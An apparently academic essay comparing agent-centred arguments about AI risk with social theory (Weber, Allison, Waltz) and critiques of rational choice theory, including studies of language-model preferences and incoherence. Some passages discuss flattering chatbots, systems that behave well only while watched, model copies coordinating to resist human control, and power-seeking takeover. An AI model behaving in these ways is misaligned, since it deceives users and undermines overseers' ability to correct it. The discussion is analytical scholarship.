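Weber ended explanations at individuals because only individuals have motives that other people can understand. Some of what he meant by understanding carries over to machines. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, he counted reasoning from ends to means, along with arithmetic, among the things people understand most clearly in one another. In this way, people can understand why Bostrom's machine, whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, would seek more computers. Weber thought ultimate values were harder to understand, especially those far from one's own. By that standard, a person could predict what the pi machine will do and still find it incomprehensible that anything would have only that goal. The argument that the machine is dangerous requires only the prediction.

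In the same work, Weber also held that a machine makes sense only through the purposes people had in making and using it. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on ratings from people who like being told they are right, and the chatbot flatters its users. A sociologist who followed Weber would explain the flattery by what the raters and the developer's staff wanted, not by any wish of the chatbot's to please them. But Weber was writing about machines that did not plan. If a system behaved well only while it expected someone to check its work, nobody's purpose in building it would explain this, and a motive of the system's own would become a serious candidate explanation.

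According to Heath in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, action in Weber's sense comes from "linguistically formulated" or otherwise meaningful mental states. A language model can write out a chain of reasoning before it acts, which looks like a motive in words. But the written reasoning may not be what produced the behavior, just as a person's stated reason may be an excuse. Weber also wanted evidence from conduct, and Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012 had no capable planning systems to observe. By Weber's standard, their account of what such systems would want was only a plausible hypothesis.

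### Goals that come before society

*Atomism versus holism in social ontology*, an essay from Understanding Society, discusses two distinctions that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think people confuse. The first is between atomists, who hold that a person could think and reason without depending on other people, and holists, who hold that even forming a concept depends on how others respond. The second is between individualists, who hold that people can depart from what social constraints prescribe, and strict collectivists, who deny it. A theorist can be both a holist and an individualist, believing that people get all their concepts from their community but still act freely within it.

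The formal versions of the agent-centered model are atomist, unlike Weber's individualism. Gallow's Sia and the agent in the theorem of Turner and colleagues both have their goals before they interact with anything. In social thought, they most resemble the men Hobbes imagined springing from the earth like mushrooms, fully grown and without ties to each other. This assumption simplifies the mathematics but fits present systems poorly. A language model learns its concepts from text that people wrote and from their reactions to its answers, so it is an unusually clear example of the social dependence that holists describe.

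Carlsmith's premise about incentives does bring in a social context, and Jackson and Pettit's account of structural explanation fits it well. A long drought ensures that if one spark fails to start a forest fire, another will. Similarly, strong incentives make a risky release likely even if one firm holds back.

The Understanding Society essay argues that such an account omits how structures work, and gives Southwest Airlines as an example of what is missing. The airline canceled thousands of flights in December 2022. Insiders and labor unions had reported for years that its software was inadequate, but the company put off an expensive upgrade, in a business where quarterly revenue matters greatly to top executives. This kind of explanation identifies features of the organization that made the failure likely, even though nobody wanted it. Carlsmith's premise about incentives is more like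 the drought than the study of the airline.

### One planner or many actors

Individualists usually explain large outcomes by adding up many small acts, as when walkers wear a path through a wood without any of them planning it. Bostrom's account of a takeover by a superintelligent machine doesn't need this step, because one system plans the outcome and is able to bring it about.

Hayek would have found agent-centered models of AI risk a strange use of individualism. According to Heath, he valued the method because it shows people the limits of their own reason. Buyers and sellers respond to the prices in front of them, not to the inflation rate, and an official who thinks in aggregates easily overestimates how well anyone can steer an economy. A theorist who expects one AI system to plan successfully against a whole society assumes the kind of foresight that Hayek doubted. The theorist can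 reasonably answer that Hayek was thinking of human planners, and that seizing control may take much less knowledge than running an economy well, but neither answer draws support from the individualist tradition.

Carlsmith's version is closer to that tradition, since he allows the damage to come from many systems together. His argument then requires the acts of those systems to reinforce one another. Elster raised this difficulty about the socialist revolution, arguing that even workers who were sure communism would make them better off might not fight for it, because fighting is dangerous and they would benefit from a victory that others won. A thousand copies of an AI model might be in the same position, even if they would all gain from resisting human control.

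Whether the copies can be treated as one agent depends on what they want. Suppose that a copy loses 100 by resisting and that each of the thousand copies gains 1 as a result, as in the earlier example of firms that lobby for a change in the law. A copy that cares only about its own share would give up 100 to gain 1, so it does nothing. But a copy that wants more decimals of pi, whoever calculates them, counts the whole gain of 1,000 and acts. Copies with the same impersonal goal have no reason to free ride, so treating them as one agent is a fair approximation. A theorist still has to show that they have such a goal, because copies of one model may work under different instructions and see different information, and so may pursue different ends.

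### Allison and the parts of a government

Arguments about AI also treat groups of people as single agents. *A Multi-Level Framework for the AI Alignment Problem* (2023) ascribes values to organizations and nations, and looks for goals common to a whole civilization. Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, observe that AI safety researchers ask whether a system's objective matches those of the relevant people or of "humanity as a whole". They add that formal work on AI safety often assumes perfectly rational agents and raises the same controversies as social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision.

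Combining preferences can be difficult even in a small group. Three people rank three policies. One prefers A to B and B to C, another prefers B to C and C to A, and the last prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent, so someone would have to choose another rule before an AI system could try to do what this group wants.

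In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, the political scientist Graham Allison (1968) argued that most writers on foreign policy treat a government as a person without noticing. They assume a "rational policy" model, in which the nation has one set of goals, sees one set of options and makes one estimate of the consequences. Allison explained the American blockade of Cuba in October 1962 with this model and then with two others, to show how much the choice of model changes the explanation.

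In the rational policy version, the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, considered six kinds of response ranging from doing nothing to invasion, and chose a naval blockade. A blockade was firmer than a protest and less dangerous than an air strike. It also left the next move to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and meant that any clash would take place where the American navy was strongest.

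Allison's "organizational process" model explains a government's actions by the routines of the organizations within it. It accounts for details that look senseless as the choices of one mind. On October 4, officials decided to send a U-2 spy plane over western Cuba, where they suspected there were missiles. In the ten days before the successful flight on October 14, the State Department pressed for less risky methods, and the Air Force and the CIA argued over whose pilots should fly. President Kennedy thought that if his government had had a week less to deliberate, it would probably have chosen less prudently.

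Routines also affected the list of options. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored a "surgical" air strike that would hit only the missile sites. The Air Force instead prepared a much larger attack, of as many as 500 sorties, that drew on its existing plans for Cuba. Its estimators had ruled out a small strike because they classed the missiles as "mobile". During the second week, civilian experts looked into this and learned that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. The small strike became an option again, but Kennedy had already chosen the blockade. In the rational policy version, the government weighed every alternative, but the small strike was not among them because of how the Air Force had classified the missiles.

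In the "bureaucratic politics" model, a government's action results from bargaining among officials with different jobs and aims, and may be one that none of them wanted. Allison illustrated this with chess. An observer who sees only the moves will assume that a single player is choosing black's moves and trying to win. Then black makes a rook move that loses a knight and gains nothing, but makes the rook the main guardian of the palace. The move makes sense if several players share control of the black pieces and one of them cares most about the rook's position.

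Some of Allison's evidence is indirect. Participants recalled that Kennedy made the Navy move the blockade line closer to Cuba to give Khrushchev more time. Allison inferred from where sailors boarded a freighter that the line had probably not moved, but he admitted that this reconstruction was somewhat speculative. He later expanded his argument into the book *Essence of Decision*. The historian Barton Bernstein contends in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* that even the book's 1999 revised edition fails to explain the crisis and leaves some of the original's conceptual problems unresolved. However, the quarrel over who should fly the U-2 does not depend on the disputed reconstruction, and is enough to show that one national goal cannot explain everything a government does.

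The organizational process model would not have satisfied Weber either, since it replaces one large actor with several smaller ones, such as the Navy and the CIA. The bureaucratic politics model does treat individual people as the actors. But Allison called them "men in jobs" and explained many of their priorities by the positions they held, so his most individualist model also relies a good deal on structure.

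An AI laboratory also has parts. A theorist who asks why "the laboratory" released a dangerous system will look for a goal that the release served. Allison would also have asked what the testing team routinely tested for, what its members could report to whom, and which options anyone had prepared. In his account, the Russian tsar in 1914 could order full mobilization or none, because the army had no plan for a partial one. Similarly, if a laboratory's engineers had prepared only to run a system for every customer or to switch it off for everyone, its managers would have only those two options, whatever they preferred.

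Allison's criticism also applies to conclusions about the AI system itself. An analyst who uses the rational policy model assumes that if a nation did something, it must have done so to serve a goal. Researchers who infer an AI system's goal from its behavior reason in the same way. The behavior may instead be a routine that the system learned in training and repeats where it no longer fits. The American fleet at Pearl Harbor similarly followed the same routine on December 7, 1941 as it had the day before, despite many warnings of war.

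### Waltz and the unitary state

A theory can treat countries as single actors and still be structural. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz assumed that each state is a unitary actor that wants at least to survive. No authority stands above states to protect them, a condition he called anarchy, so each must look after itself. When one state becomes powerful enough to threaten others, they build up their forces or form alliances. Waltz explained this pattern by anarchy and the distribution of power among states, leaving out the states' ideologies and the character of their leaders.

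In a later article, Waltz applied the theory to nuclear weapons. He thought they were perhaps the greatest change in history in what individual states can do, but he denied that they had changed the structure of international politics, because states still had no protector above them. A change in the number of great powers, however, does affect how states seek security.

Waltz and Weber therefore disagree about who counts as an actor, which is a separate question from whether actors' aims or their positions explain what happens. This matters for AI because many structural arguments resemble Waltz's. Someone who argues that the United States and China will race to build advanced AI because neither can trust the other to hold back explains the race by the two countries' positions, but also treats each country as a single actor with one set of preferences. Allison's questions about agencies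 and officials are as much a problem for this argument as for a theory about a single machine. Allison granted that treating nations as rational individuals is a useful shorthand for many purposes, and a defender of the race argument can say the same. The shorthand fails when disagreement inside a country would change what the country does, for instance if a legislature refused to fund the race.

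### Sarkar and Faik's charge

Sarkar and Faik (2026) write in *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* that the dominant way of studying and building AI systems rests on "reduced-form methodological individualism", with the individual agent as the basic unit. By "reduced-form" they seem to mean that social influences enter the analysis only through their effect on single agents. They mainly criticize alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act on acceptable values, rather than the argument that such systems might seize power.

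Sarkar and Faik grant that some of this research considers social life, but object that it reduces social life to individual incentives. They cite Stańczak and colleagues, who treat fitting AI systems to existing institutions as a principal-agent problem, the economists' model of one party who relies on another with different interests. They also cite Leibo and colleagues, who study the norms of different settings through the sanctions that individuals apply. Sarkar and Faik accept that such methods are technically useful, but argue that researchers who use only these methods can learn which values a system reproduces, but not how organizations, institutions and communities formed those values.

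Sarkar and Faik propose to study this with institutional logics, a theory from organizational research. It holds that family, community, religion, state, market, profession and corporation each supply their own standard of what is rational and appropriate. People following market logic justify a decision by profit, and those following professional logic justify it by expertise. An analyst would ask which logic guided a company when it decided who should rate a model's answers and what instructions to give them. The analyst would also ask whether the company follows a second logic, such as an ethical one, or only borrows its language. Sarkar and Faik call a logic borrowed in this way "hijacked". Later steps trace how the finished system might spread its logic into other fields and what harm could follow.

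Sarkar and Faik apply this approach to an imaginary university that buys an AI tutoring system from a company. They identify both professional and market logics in the university and predict insecure employment for the graduate students who now do the tutoring. They expect the professors on the oversight committee to limit any decline in teaching standards. One step of the analysis is weak, because they treat the long contract with the company as a sign that the two logics are truly combined, but a university that only pretended to care about professional standards could sign an equally long contract. They call the example illustrative and say a real case would need a separate study.

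Sarkar and Faik's charge of individualism fits some of their examples better than others. Leibo and colleagues come closest to following Weber's rule, since they approach norms through what individuals do to one another. The principal-agent model belongs to rational choice theory, but using it breaks Weber's rule if the principal is an institution with a single set of interests. The objection that institutions shape values applies to atomism, and Weber would have agreed with it. Sarkar and Faik themselves name his ideas about values as a forerunner of institutional logics.

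A defender of alignment research could also answer that an engineer has to adjust something definite, such as a reward or a penalty, and can do so without believing that values originate in isolated individuals. Alignment research can also borrow from economics without ignoring institutions. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (2026), for example, draws on the economists Ronald Coase, Armen Alchian and Steven Cheung to propose arrangements under which ethical constraints become internal costs. Sarkar and Faik leave room for this kind of work. They describe the organizational decisions they study as compatible with a rational choice analysis, and they call for research on how institutional logics enter individuals' reasoning, which an individualist would ask them to explain.

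## Rational choice theory's empirical record, and the same charges against AI models

Agent-centered models of AI risk take their picture of a decision-maker from rational choice theory, which political scientists have applied to elections, legislatures and pressure groups since the 1950s. Donald Green and Ian Shapiro's *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), the first review of the results as a whole, concluded that many tests of the theory were too badly designed to matter, and that most of the sound ones either counted against it or supported banal claims.

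The book argues both that theorists can adjust the theory to fit whatever people do, which leaves it empty, and that its definite predictions about behavior are often wrong. No single version can have both faults, since evidence cannot contradict a version that fits everything. But a theorist can defend a strict version until the evidence goes against it and then switch to a loose one. Green and Shapiro thought this happened regularly.

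### What Green and Shapiro found wrong

Green and Shapiro chose four subjects on which the theory had the best reputation: voter turnout, collective action, the behavior of legislators, and competition between candidates. Lima (2018), in *Críticas à teoria da escolha racional e hierarquias de conhecimento*, a review mostly hostile to their book, reports that they counted methodological individualism and utility maximization among the theory's standard assumptions. An individualist need not accept that people maximize anything, so the failures Green and Shapiro describe count against rational choice theory but not against Weber's rule.

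The first defect Green and Shapiro describe is theory fitted after the fact. If people join a dangerous protest that would have gone ahead without them, a theorist can say that they enjoyed the solidarity, count that as a benefit, and conclude that joining was rational. Green and Shapiro found that writers on collective action often treated whatever influenced participation as an incentive in this way. They also complained that theorists who assume different goals or attitudes to risk can derive opposite predictions from the same theory.

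Vague predictions are another defect. A model of free riding may imply that nobody will contribute to a common cause, but a survey will find that some people do. If the theorist never said what percentage would refute the model, 5 percent and 30 percent can both pass as "low". Similarly, models of legislatures often imply that decisions are unstable because a majority can be found to overturn any of them, as in the earlier example of three people whose majority preferences ran in a circle. Green and Shapiro objected that researchers who tested this had no precise definition of instability.

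Green and Shapiro also accused theorists of selecting favorable evidence. They singled out William Riker, a founder of the approach in political science, for using only historical stories that confirmed his thesis. They regarded many laboratory experiments as mere demonstrations because the experiments had no control group. Lima answers that historians and other qualitative researchers choose favorable cases too, which is probably true but doesn't make Riker's cases better evidence.

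The remaining defect is an arbitrary limit on the theory's domain. A theorist who finds that the theory fails for voters may say that it was only ever meant for candidates, whose careers are at stake. The limit might be correct, but Green and Shapiro objected to drawing it only after the failure and without a theoretical reason. They traced all four defects to the ambition to find a universal theory of politics, and recommended narrower generalizations.

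### Why anyone votes

Voter turnout is the theory's best-known failure. Suppose that a voter would gain $10,000 if her candidate won, and has a one in ten million chance of casting the deciding vote. Her expected gain from voting is $10,000 divided by ten million, or $0.001. If the trip to the polling station costs her $5 in time and bus fare, voting costs 5,000 times her expected gain. She would break even only if her chance of deciding the election were one in 2,000. The economist Anthony Downs set out the basic calculation in 1957. The economist Herbert Gintis recalls that the political scientist Morris Fiorina called turnout "the paradox that ate rational choice theory", and notes that such models greatly underpredict turnout in all but the smallest elections.

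Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, found it bizarre that a theory meant to explain politics should conclude that voting, the fundamental political act, is typically irrational. In their version, a person votes if

pB + D > C

where p is the chance of deciding the election, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, C is the cost of voting, and D is the satisfaction the person gets from the act itself, above all from doing a citizen's duty. If the voter in the example values doing her duty at $6, the left side is $6.001 and she votes. A neighbor who values it at $4 stays at home, and the theory calls him rational too.

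Critics call the duty term a rescue because the theory fails without it, and adding it seems to reduce the theory to the claim that people who want to vote do so. In a 2006 commentary on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, Peter Ordeshook acknowledged the suspicion that he and Riker had made voters rational by definition. He replied that nobody calls it a tautology to say that people go to restaurants because they are hungry. People accept that diners eat to satisfy themselves and not to reduce world hunger, so he saw no reason to object when voters also seek a private satisfaction.

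In the restaurant example, hunger has signs other than eating, so a researcher can ask people when they last ate and then predict who will go to lunch. Similarly, if a survey asks people how strongly they feel a duty to vote, and those with the strongest feelings turn out most, the duty term has empirical content. Riker and Ordeshook did use survey answers and found that turnout rose with the sense of duty, so they had not simply defined voters as rational. But they had mainly confirmed that people who feel a duty to vote are more likely to vote, which a political scientist could have discovered without calculating expected benefits.

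Other theorists tried to explain turnout without the duty term. One attempt sets the cost of voting close to zero, but even a cost of one cent is ten times the expected gain in the example. Another uses game theory: if everyone reasoned that voting was pointless and stayed at home, a single voter could decide the election and collect the whole $10,000, so universal abstention can't be the solution. With the right assumptions, game-theoretic models produce high turnout, but Lima reports Green and Shapiro's objection that this result disappears once voters are uncertain about one another.

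Some economists instead assume that voters care about other people. If the better candidate would make each of 300 million citizens $50 better off, the total benefit is $15 billion, and a one in ten million chance of securing it is worth $1,500. A voter who values a stranger's dollar at about one cent of her own would value that chance at $15, enough to cover the bus fare. In a country half as large, her chance of deciding the election would be roughly twice as great but half as many people would benefit, so her vote would be worth about the same. This explains why people vote in large elections as well as small ones without simply assuming that they enjoy voting. But it requires voters to be generous and confident that they know which candidate is better for everyone else. *Rational Theories of Voter Turnout*, a literature survey, concludes that models which give a role to social groups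 and learning do better than "pure" rational choice.

### Changes at the margin

Defenders of the theory often say it was meant to explain why turnout changes, not why people vote at all. Economists can predict that people will buy less coffee when the price goes up without explaining why anyone likes it. Similarly, the theory predicts that fewer people will vote if voting becomes harder and that more will vote if the race is close. Ordeshook recalled that the original aim of the 1968 article was to show that people respond to how competitive an election is, though he admitted that the data on this were weak.

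The defense explains the effect of costs much better than the effect of closeness. Suppose the value citizens place on doing their duty by voting is spread evenly from $0 to $10, and voting costs $4. About 60 percent will vote. If the cost rises to $5, turnout falls to about 50 percent, which is a large and testable effect. If the cost stays at $4 but the race becomes so close that each voter's chance of deciding it is ten times greater, the expected gain rises from $0.001 to $0.01, and turnout rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point. So if a close race in a large electorate brings out noticeably more voters, this calculation cannot be the reason, unless people greatly overestimate their chances. More likely causes would be that parties campaign harder in close races or that newspapers write more about them.

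Critics also doubt that predictions about changes are worth as much as they seem. *A Model That Pretends to Explain Everything*, a polemic against the approach, points out that such predictions rely heavily on the proviso "other things equal". Its mocking example is that, with this proviso, being tall raises a person's chance of hitting the moon with their head. The objection is fair when nobody can identify the other things or hold them constant. It has less force against a study that compares, say, districts that closed polling stations with similar districts that did not.

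Levesque (2004), in the unpublished conference paper *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theories, a Mistaken Diagnosis*, offers a more radical defense, denying that turnout tests the theory at all. He compares voting with buying a lottery ticket. Millions of people buy tickets, yet nobody concludes that tickets are a good investment. Downs likewise showed that voting has a negative expected benefit, and this remains true however many people vote. This defense preserves the calculation but gives up the explanation, because a theory that only calculates which actions have a positive expected benefit cannot also predict what voters will do.

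### Whether any political science would pass

Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, concedes "a kernel of truth" in the charges, because the theory's users had built far more models than they had tested. But he thinks Green and Shapiro misunderstood what a test can show. The theory's core is a "thin" concept of rationality, in which people have consistent preferences and pursue their goals efficiently. Johnson agrees that this concept is nearly empty by itself. To explain anything, a theorist has to add what the actors want, what they know and which rules they face. When the resulting model fails, the natural conclusion is that the theorist described the situation wrongly and should describe it again.

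This is a reasonable account of how scientists work. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus off its predicted course, they kept Newton's laws and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They could test this by looking for the planet through a telescope, and they found Neptune. A new assumption about voters' motives likewise deserves credit only if it leads to a prediction about something other than the fact it was introduced to explain.

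Johnson's own example shows how easy it is to skip this step. Green had found, with another co-author, that self-interest had little effect on white Americans' opinions about court-ordered busing to desegregate schools, but a considerable effect on who joined protests against it. He inferred that people think differently when forming opinions than when acting. Johnson considers this a poor explanation and sketches one based on rational choice. Stating an opinion in a survey takes almost no effort, it may improve someone's reputation with family and friends, and a person whose children are not affected may fear that the government will interfere with her next. These motives are plausible, and Johnson calls his account only a sketch, but he chose them to fit a result that was already known.

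Johnson is more persuasive when he argues that a theory should be compared with its rivals. Green and Shapiro mention culture, norms, psychology and institutions as alternatives, but do not develop them into a theory that makes predictions. Johnson extends the point to limits on rational choice theory's domain. He argues that critics cannot tell an arbitrary limit from a justified one without a theory of where each kind of explanation applies, which is the sort of general theory they reject. This goes too far, because a reader does not need a general theory of which patients a drug should help to object to a trial that drops patients after they get worse.

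*Critical Review* devoted a double issue to the book in 1995, and *The Rational Choice Controversy* (Friedman 1996) reprinted the issue's thirteen essays with a rejoinder from Green and Shapiro. Several contributors complained that Green and Shapiro defined an empirical contribution so narrowly that hardly anyone in political science had ever made one. If this is true, Green and Shapiro were wrong to single out rational choice, but it doesn't follow that the approach has succeeded. The complaint is also awkward for theorists who had recommended rational choice as a more scientific way to study politics. Other contributors defended the theory for exposing errors in reasoning, whether or not anyone tests it. Olson's argument about lobbying, for example, does this even if many people contribute in practice.

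Cox (1999) replied most directly, arguing in *The Empirical Content of Rational Choice Theory* that the theory does have confirmed content of its own. He added that a book designed to illustrate errors of method was poorly suited to show that a whole literature had found nothing. Debra Satz and John Ferejohn had proposed that the theory works best where circumstances leave actors little choice. Hindmoor (2010), in *Major Combat Operations Have Ended*, finds that both sides refined their positions after 1994, and that changes in how researchers use and defend the theory gave the two sides more common ground.

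### Whether any behavior maximizes something

Whether rational choice theory is empty depends on what people are supposed to maximize. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who maximizes money would accept one cent, but many people refuse low offers. This refutes the claim that people maximize money. It doesn't refute the claim that they maximize utility, because a theorist can say that the players who refused preferred a fair outcome to a small amount of money, and could have found some preference to fit any other result.

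Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised the same difficulty about AI in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018). He was answering a popular argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximize expected utility, because a system with inconsistent preferences would waste its resources. Suppose a system prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 for each trade it likes. It starts with A, pays to swap it for C, pays to swap C for B, and pays to swap B for A. It has A again but is $3 poorer. According to the argument, a highly capable system would avoid such losses.

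Shah replied that any behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that turns left or right ten times can follow 1,024 possible sequences of turns. If the sequence it follows has a utility of 1 and the other 1,023 have a utility of 0, the robot has maximized utility, even if a broken motor made it turn at random. The system that lost $3 can likewise be described as preferring going around in circles to keeping the money. We therefore can't predict from consistency whether a system will gather resources or resist shutdown unless we also know what kind of thing it values.

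Defenders of agent-centered models can respond by restricting what the utility function is about. If a system's utility depends only on how many decimals of pi are on record at the end of the year, then going around in circles is a waste and computers are useful. The restriction makes the model informative, but it is an additional assumption about the system, just as a sense of duty is an additional assumption about a voter. Like Johnson's thin rationality, the model predicts little until someone adds such assumptions. The theorem of Turner and colleagues makes one such assumption, because it attaches rewards to the states a system can reach and not to whole sequences of actions. Carlsmith's assumption that the system plans is of a different kind, because it concerns how the system works inside, which researchers can investigate.

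Katja Grace, another AI researcher, answered Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She accepted that any behavior fits some utility function, but argued that a system whose preferences about outcomes conflict still has a reason to fix them, because it is losing something by its own standards. On this view, coherence arguments describe a pressure on AI systems, not a property they must already have. How much the pressure matters depends on whether the system notices the conflict and can change itself, and on whether its developers change it first.

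The philosopher Elliott Thornley disputes even the claim that a system must have a complete ranking of outcomes to avoid losses. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he considers agents that have no preference between some options and would still have none if one option became slightly better. Such an agent might trade A for B, then B for a slightly worse version of A, and end up worse off than it began. But it can avoid this loss by never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, even though no single utility function represents its preferences. If Thornley is right, designers may be able to build capable systems that do not fit the usual model.

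The emptiness charge also applies, more practically, to a researcher who believes that an AI system has a dangerous goal and treats bad behavior as confirmation and good behavior as a sign that the system is hiding the goal. No behavior could then count against the belief, so it would clearly be a theory fitted after the fact. As with the duty term, the remedy is to give the hypothesis content by stating in advance where the hidden goal would make a difference. The researcher could predict, for example, that the system will behave worse when its instructions suggest that nobody is checking, and should give up the hypothesis if repeated tests find no difference.

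### Whether models have consistent preferences

Showing that rational choice theory does not fit behavior requires experiments. There are many on human beings, and the best known are by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked participants to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these participants, 72 percent chose the certain rescue. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the first program 400 people would certainly die, and under the second there was a one-third chance that no one would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In this group, 78 percent chose the gamble. Expected utility theory requires people to make the same choice however the options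 are described, a condition called invariance. Lima notes that such effects of wording are hard to predict.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described many possible outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They presented every pair in both orders and combined the answers. They then fitted a statistical model that gives each outcome an average utility and some random variation. Under this model, an outcome with a much higher average than another is chosen nearly every time, and two outcomes with similar averages are each chosen about half the time.

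The fit improved as models became more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, making up less than 1 percent of the cases tested in the largest models. The largest models also valued gambles closer to the average value of the possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When open questions let them name any of several outcomes, these models chose the one with the highest estimated utility more than 60 percent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would exchange roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

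These results count against the idea that a language model's answers are just noise, since random answers would produce many circular preferences. It is less clear that the answers reveal values. The experimenters made the models choose, so even a model with no view about whose life matters more had to give an answer. If a habit picked up from its training text tips its answers slightly but consistently, the statistical method will turn that habit into an exchange rate. Combining the answers from both orders of the options hides another kind of inconsistency. A model that always picks the first option will pick each outcome half the time, and the method will record it as indifferent. That may be the most sensible way to score such answers, but a model that chooses by position does not seem to have coherent preferences about the outcomes.

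Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) followed up the first of these doubts in *Randomness, Not Representation*. They found that language models' answers to questions about values shifted considerably with the format of the question, and that forced comparisons like those used by Mazeika and colleagues gave different results once the model could answer that it had no preference. This is a failure of invariance, much like the one Kahneman and Tversky found in people. It means that a precise exchange rate partly reflects the design of the questionnaire, though it does not show that the models have no preferences, any more than the disease experiment shows this of people.

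Even perfectly stable answers would not be enough to show that AI models are dangerous. In these experiments, the models compare short descriptions, and their choices have no consequences. Surveys of voters have the same weakness. In the busing study, self-interest affected protests but hardly affected opinions. An agent-centered model applies only to a system that acts on its preferences over many steps, so evidence from long tasks is more relevant.

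In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues (2026) asked whether models that fail at such tasks do so by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They ran models many times on the same problems and divided the error into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which changes. They defined incoherence as the share of the total error that comes from variance.

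Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that answers 110 every time has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its answers average 100, so all the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. The first looks like a system with the wrong target, while the second seems to have the right target but makes random errors in pursuing it.

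Hägele and colleagues applied the measure to multiple-choice science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, with models that included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The longer the models spent reasoning and acting, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy problems, but were sometimes less coherent on hard ones. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate a procedure that searches for the lowest point of a curve, larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

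Critics soon replied, including in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. One problem is that incoherence measures the share of error that comes from variance, not the amount of variance. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 100 and a variance of 25, while a larger one has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 4. Incoherence rises from 20 percent to 80 percent, although the larger model is far more accurate and its answers vary much less. A rise in incoherence may therefore mean only that developers removed the systematic errors first.

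Varied failures are also compatible with a steady goal. A weak chess player who badly wants to win will lose in a different way each time, and an observer who saw only the lost games would find little consistency in the moves. Consistent failures don't establish a goal either, since a calculator with a faulty key makes the same mistake every time without wanting anything. The results do make it less plausible that the models Hägele and colleagues tested were carrying out a single hidden plan throughout their long tasks. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the tasks gave them no chance to gain anything a power-seeking system would want.

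## When constraint or selection makes behavior look rational

In *Rational Choice and Social Theory* (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn traced the successes of rational choice theory to circumstances that leave people few options. If they are right, these successes are evidence about the circumstances and reveal little about people's minds. Training constrains AI systems in a comparable way, so a system may act as if it had a goal because of what its developers rewarded.

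### Firms, parties and voters

Economists predict that firms in competitive markets will maximize profit, regardless of their managers' psychology. One manager may love money and another may only want to keep her staff employed, but both will lose the business if its costs stay above its revenue. Voters are under no such pressure, because a careless vote has almost no consequences for the voter. According to Protevi's (2016) *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*, Satz and Ferejohn considered political parties much more predictable than individual voters because parties, like firms, compete for something scarce.

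Another of their examples comes from James Scott's work on peasants who live close to starvation and avoid risk. Suppose a family needs 100 sacks of grain a year and can plant one of two varieties. One yields 110 sacks every year. The other yields 200 in a good year and 60 in a bad one, an average of 130 if good and bad years are equally common. Most families will plant the first variety, and any that gamble on the second will probably not last many years. An economist can therefore infer the peasants' preference for safety from their situation, without asking them.

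Satz and Ferejohn did not deny that people have beliefs and desires, or that these sometimes explain what people do. They held that a rational choice explanation requires only that people act as if they were maximizing something. They also warned against building a theory of human psychology from cases where people have few options. The peasants' choice of grain, for instance, is poor evidence of how they would invest if they were rich.

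This proposal would explain why the theory fails for voter turnout. It also answers Green and Shapiro's charge that theorists limit the theory's domain arbitrarily, because it gives a reason for the limit. In reply to Green and Shapiro, Ferejohn and Satz allowed that a single account of what causes action may hold only for certain kinds of choice. But the proposal does not fit the record on candidates and legislators, who compete for office, because Green and Shapiro thought the theory had achieved little there too. A defender could answer that many legislators hold safe seats and so face little pressure. To avoid circular reasoning, the defender would have to measure that pressure by something other than how well the theory predicts.

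### Survival without calculation

Economists had long used a related argument about firms. Armen Alchian, in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), argued that profits determine which firms survive, however those firms reason. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read him as saying that firms know too little about the results of their choices to maximize profit. Economists could still make useful predictions, because the firms that happened to suit their market would survive.

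Essential Scholars (2023) illustrates the argument with drivers who leave Chicago by many routes, only one of which has gas stations. Only the drivers who took that route get far. Someone who met them 500 miles away might think they had all planned the trip well, although some may have picked the road by tossing a coin.

Alchian pointed out that a firm can survive on any positive profit, even one well below the largest it could have made. Suppose three firms sell the same product for $11 a unit, and their costs per unit are $8, $10 and $12. The firm with costs of $12 fails, but the firm with costs of $10 survives even though a cheaper method exists. It will fail only if competition pushes the price below $10, so surviving firms behave more like profit maximizers where competition is stronger.

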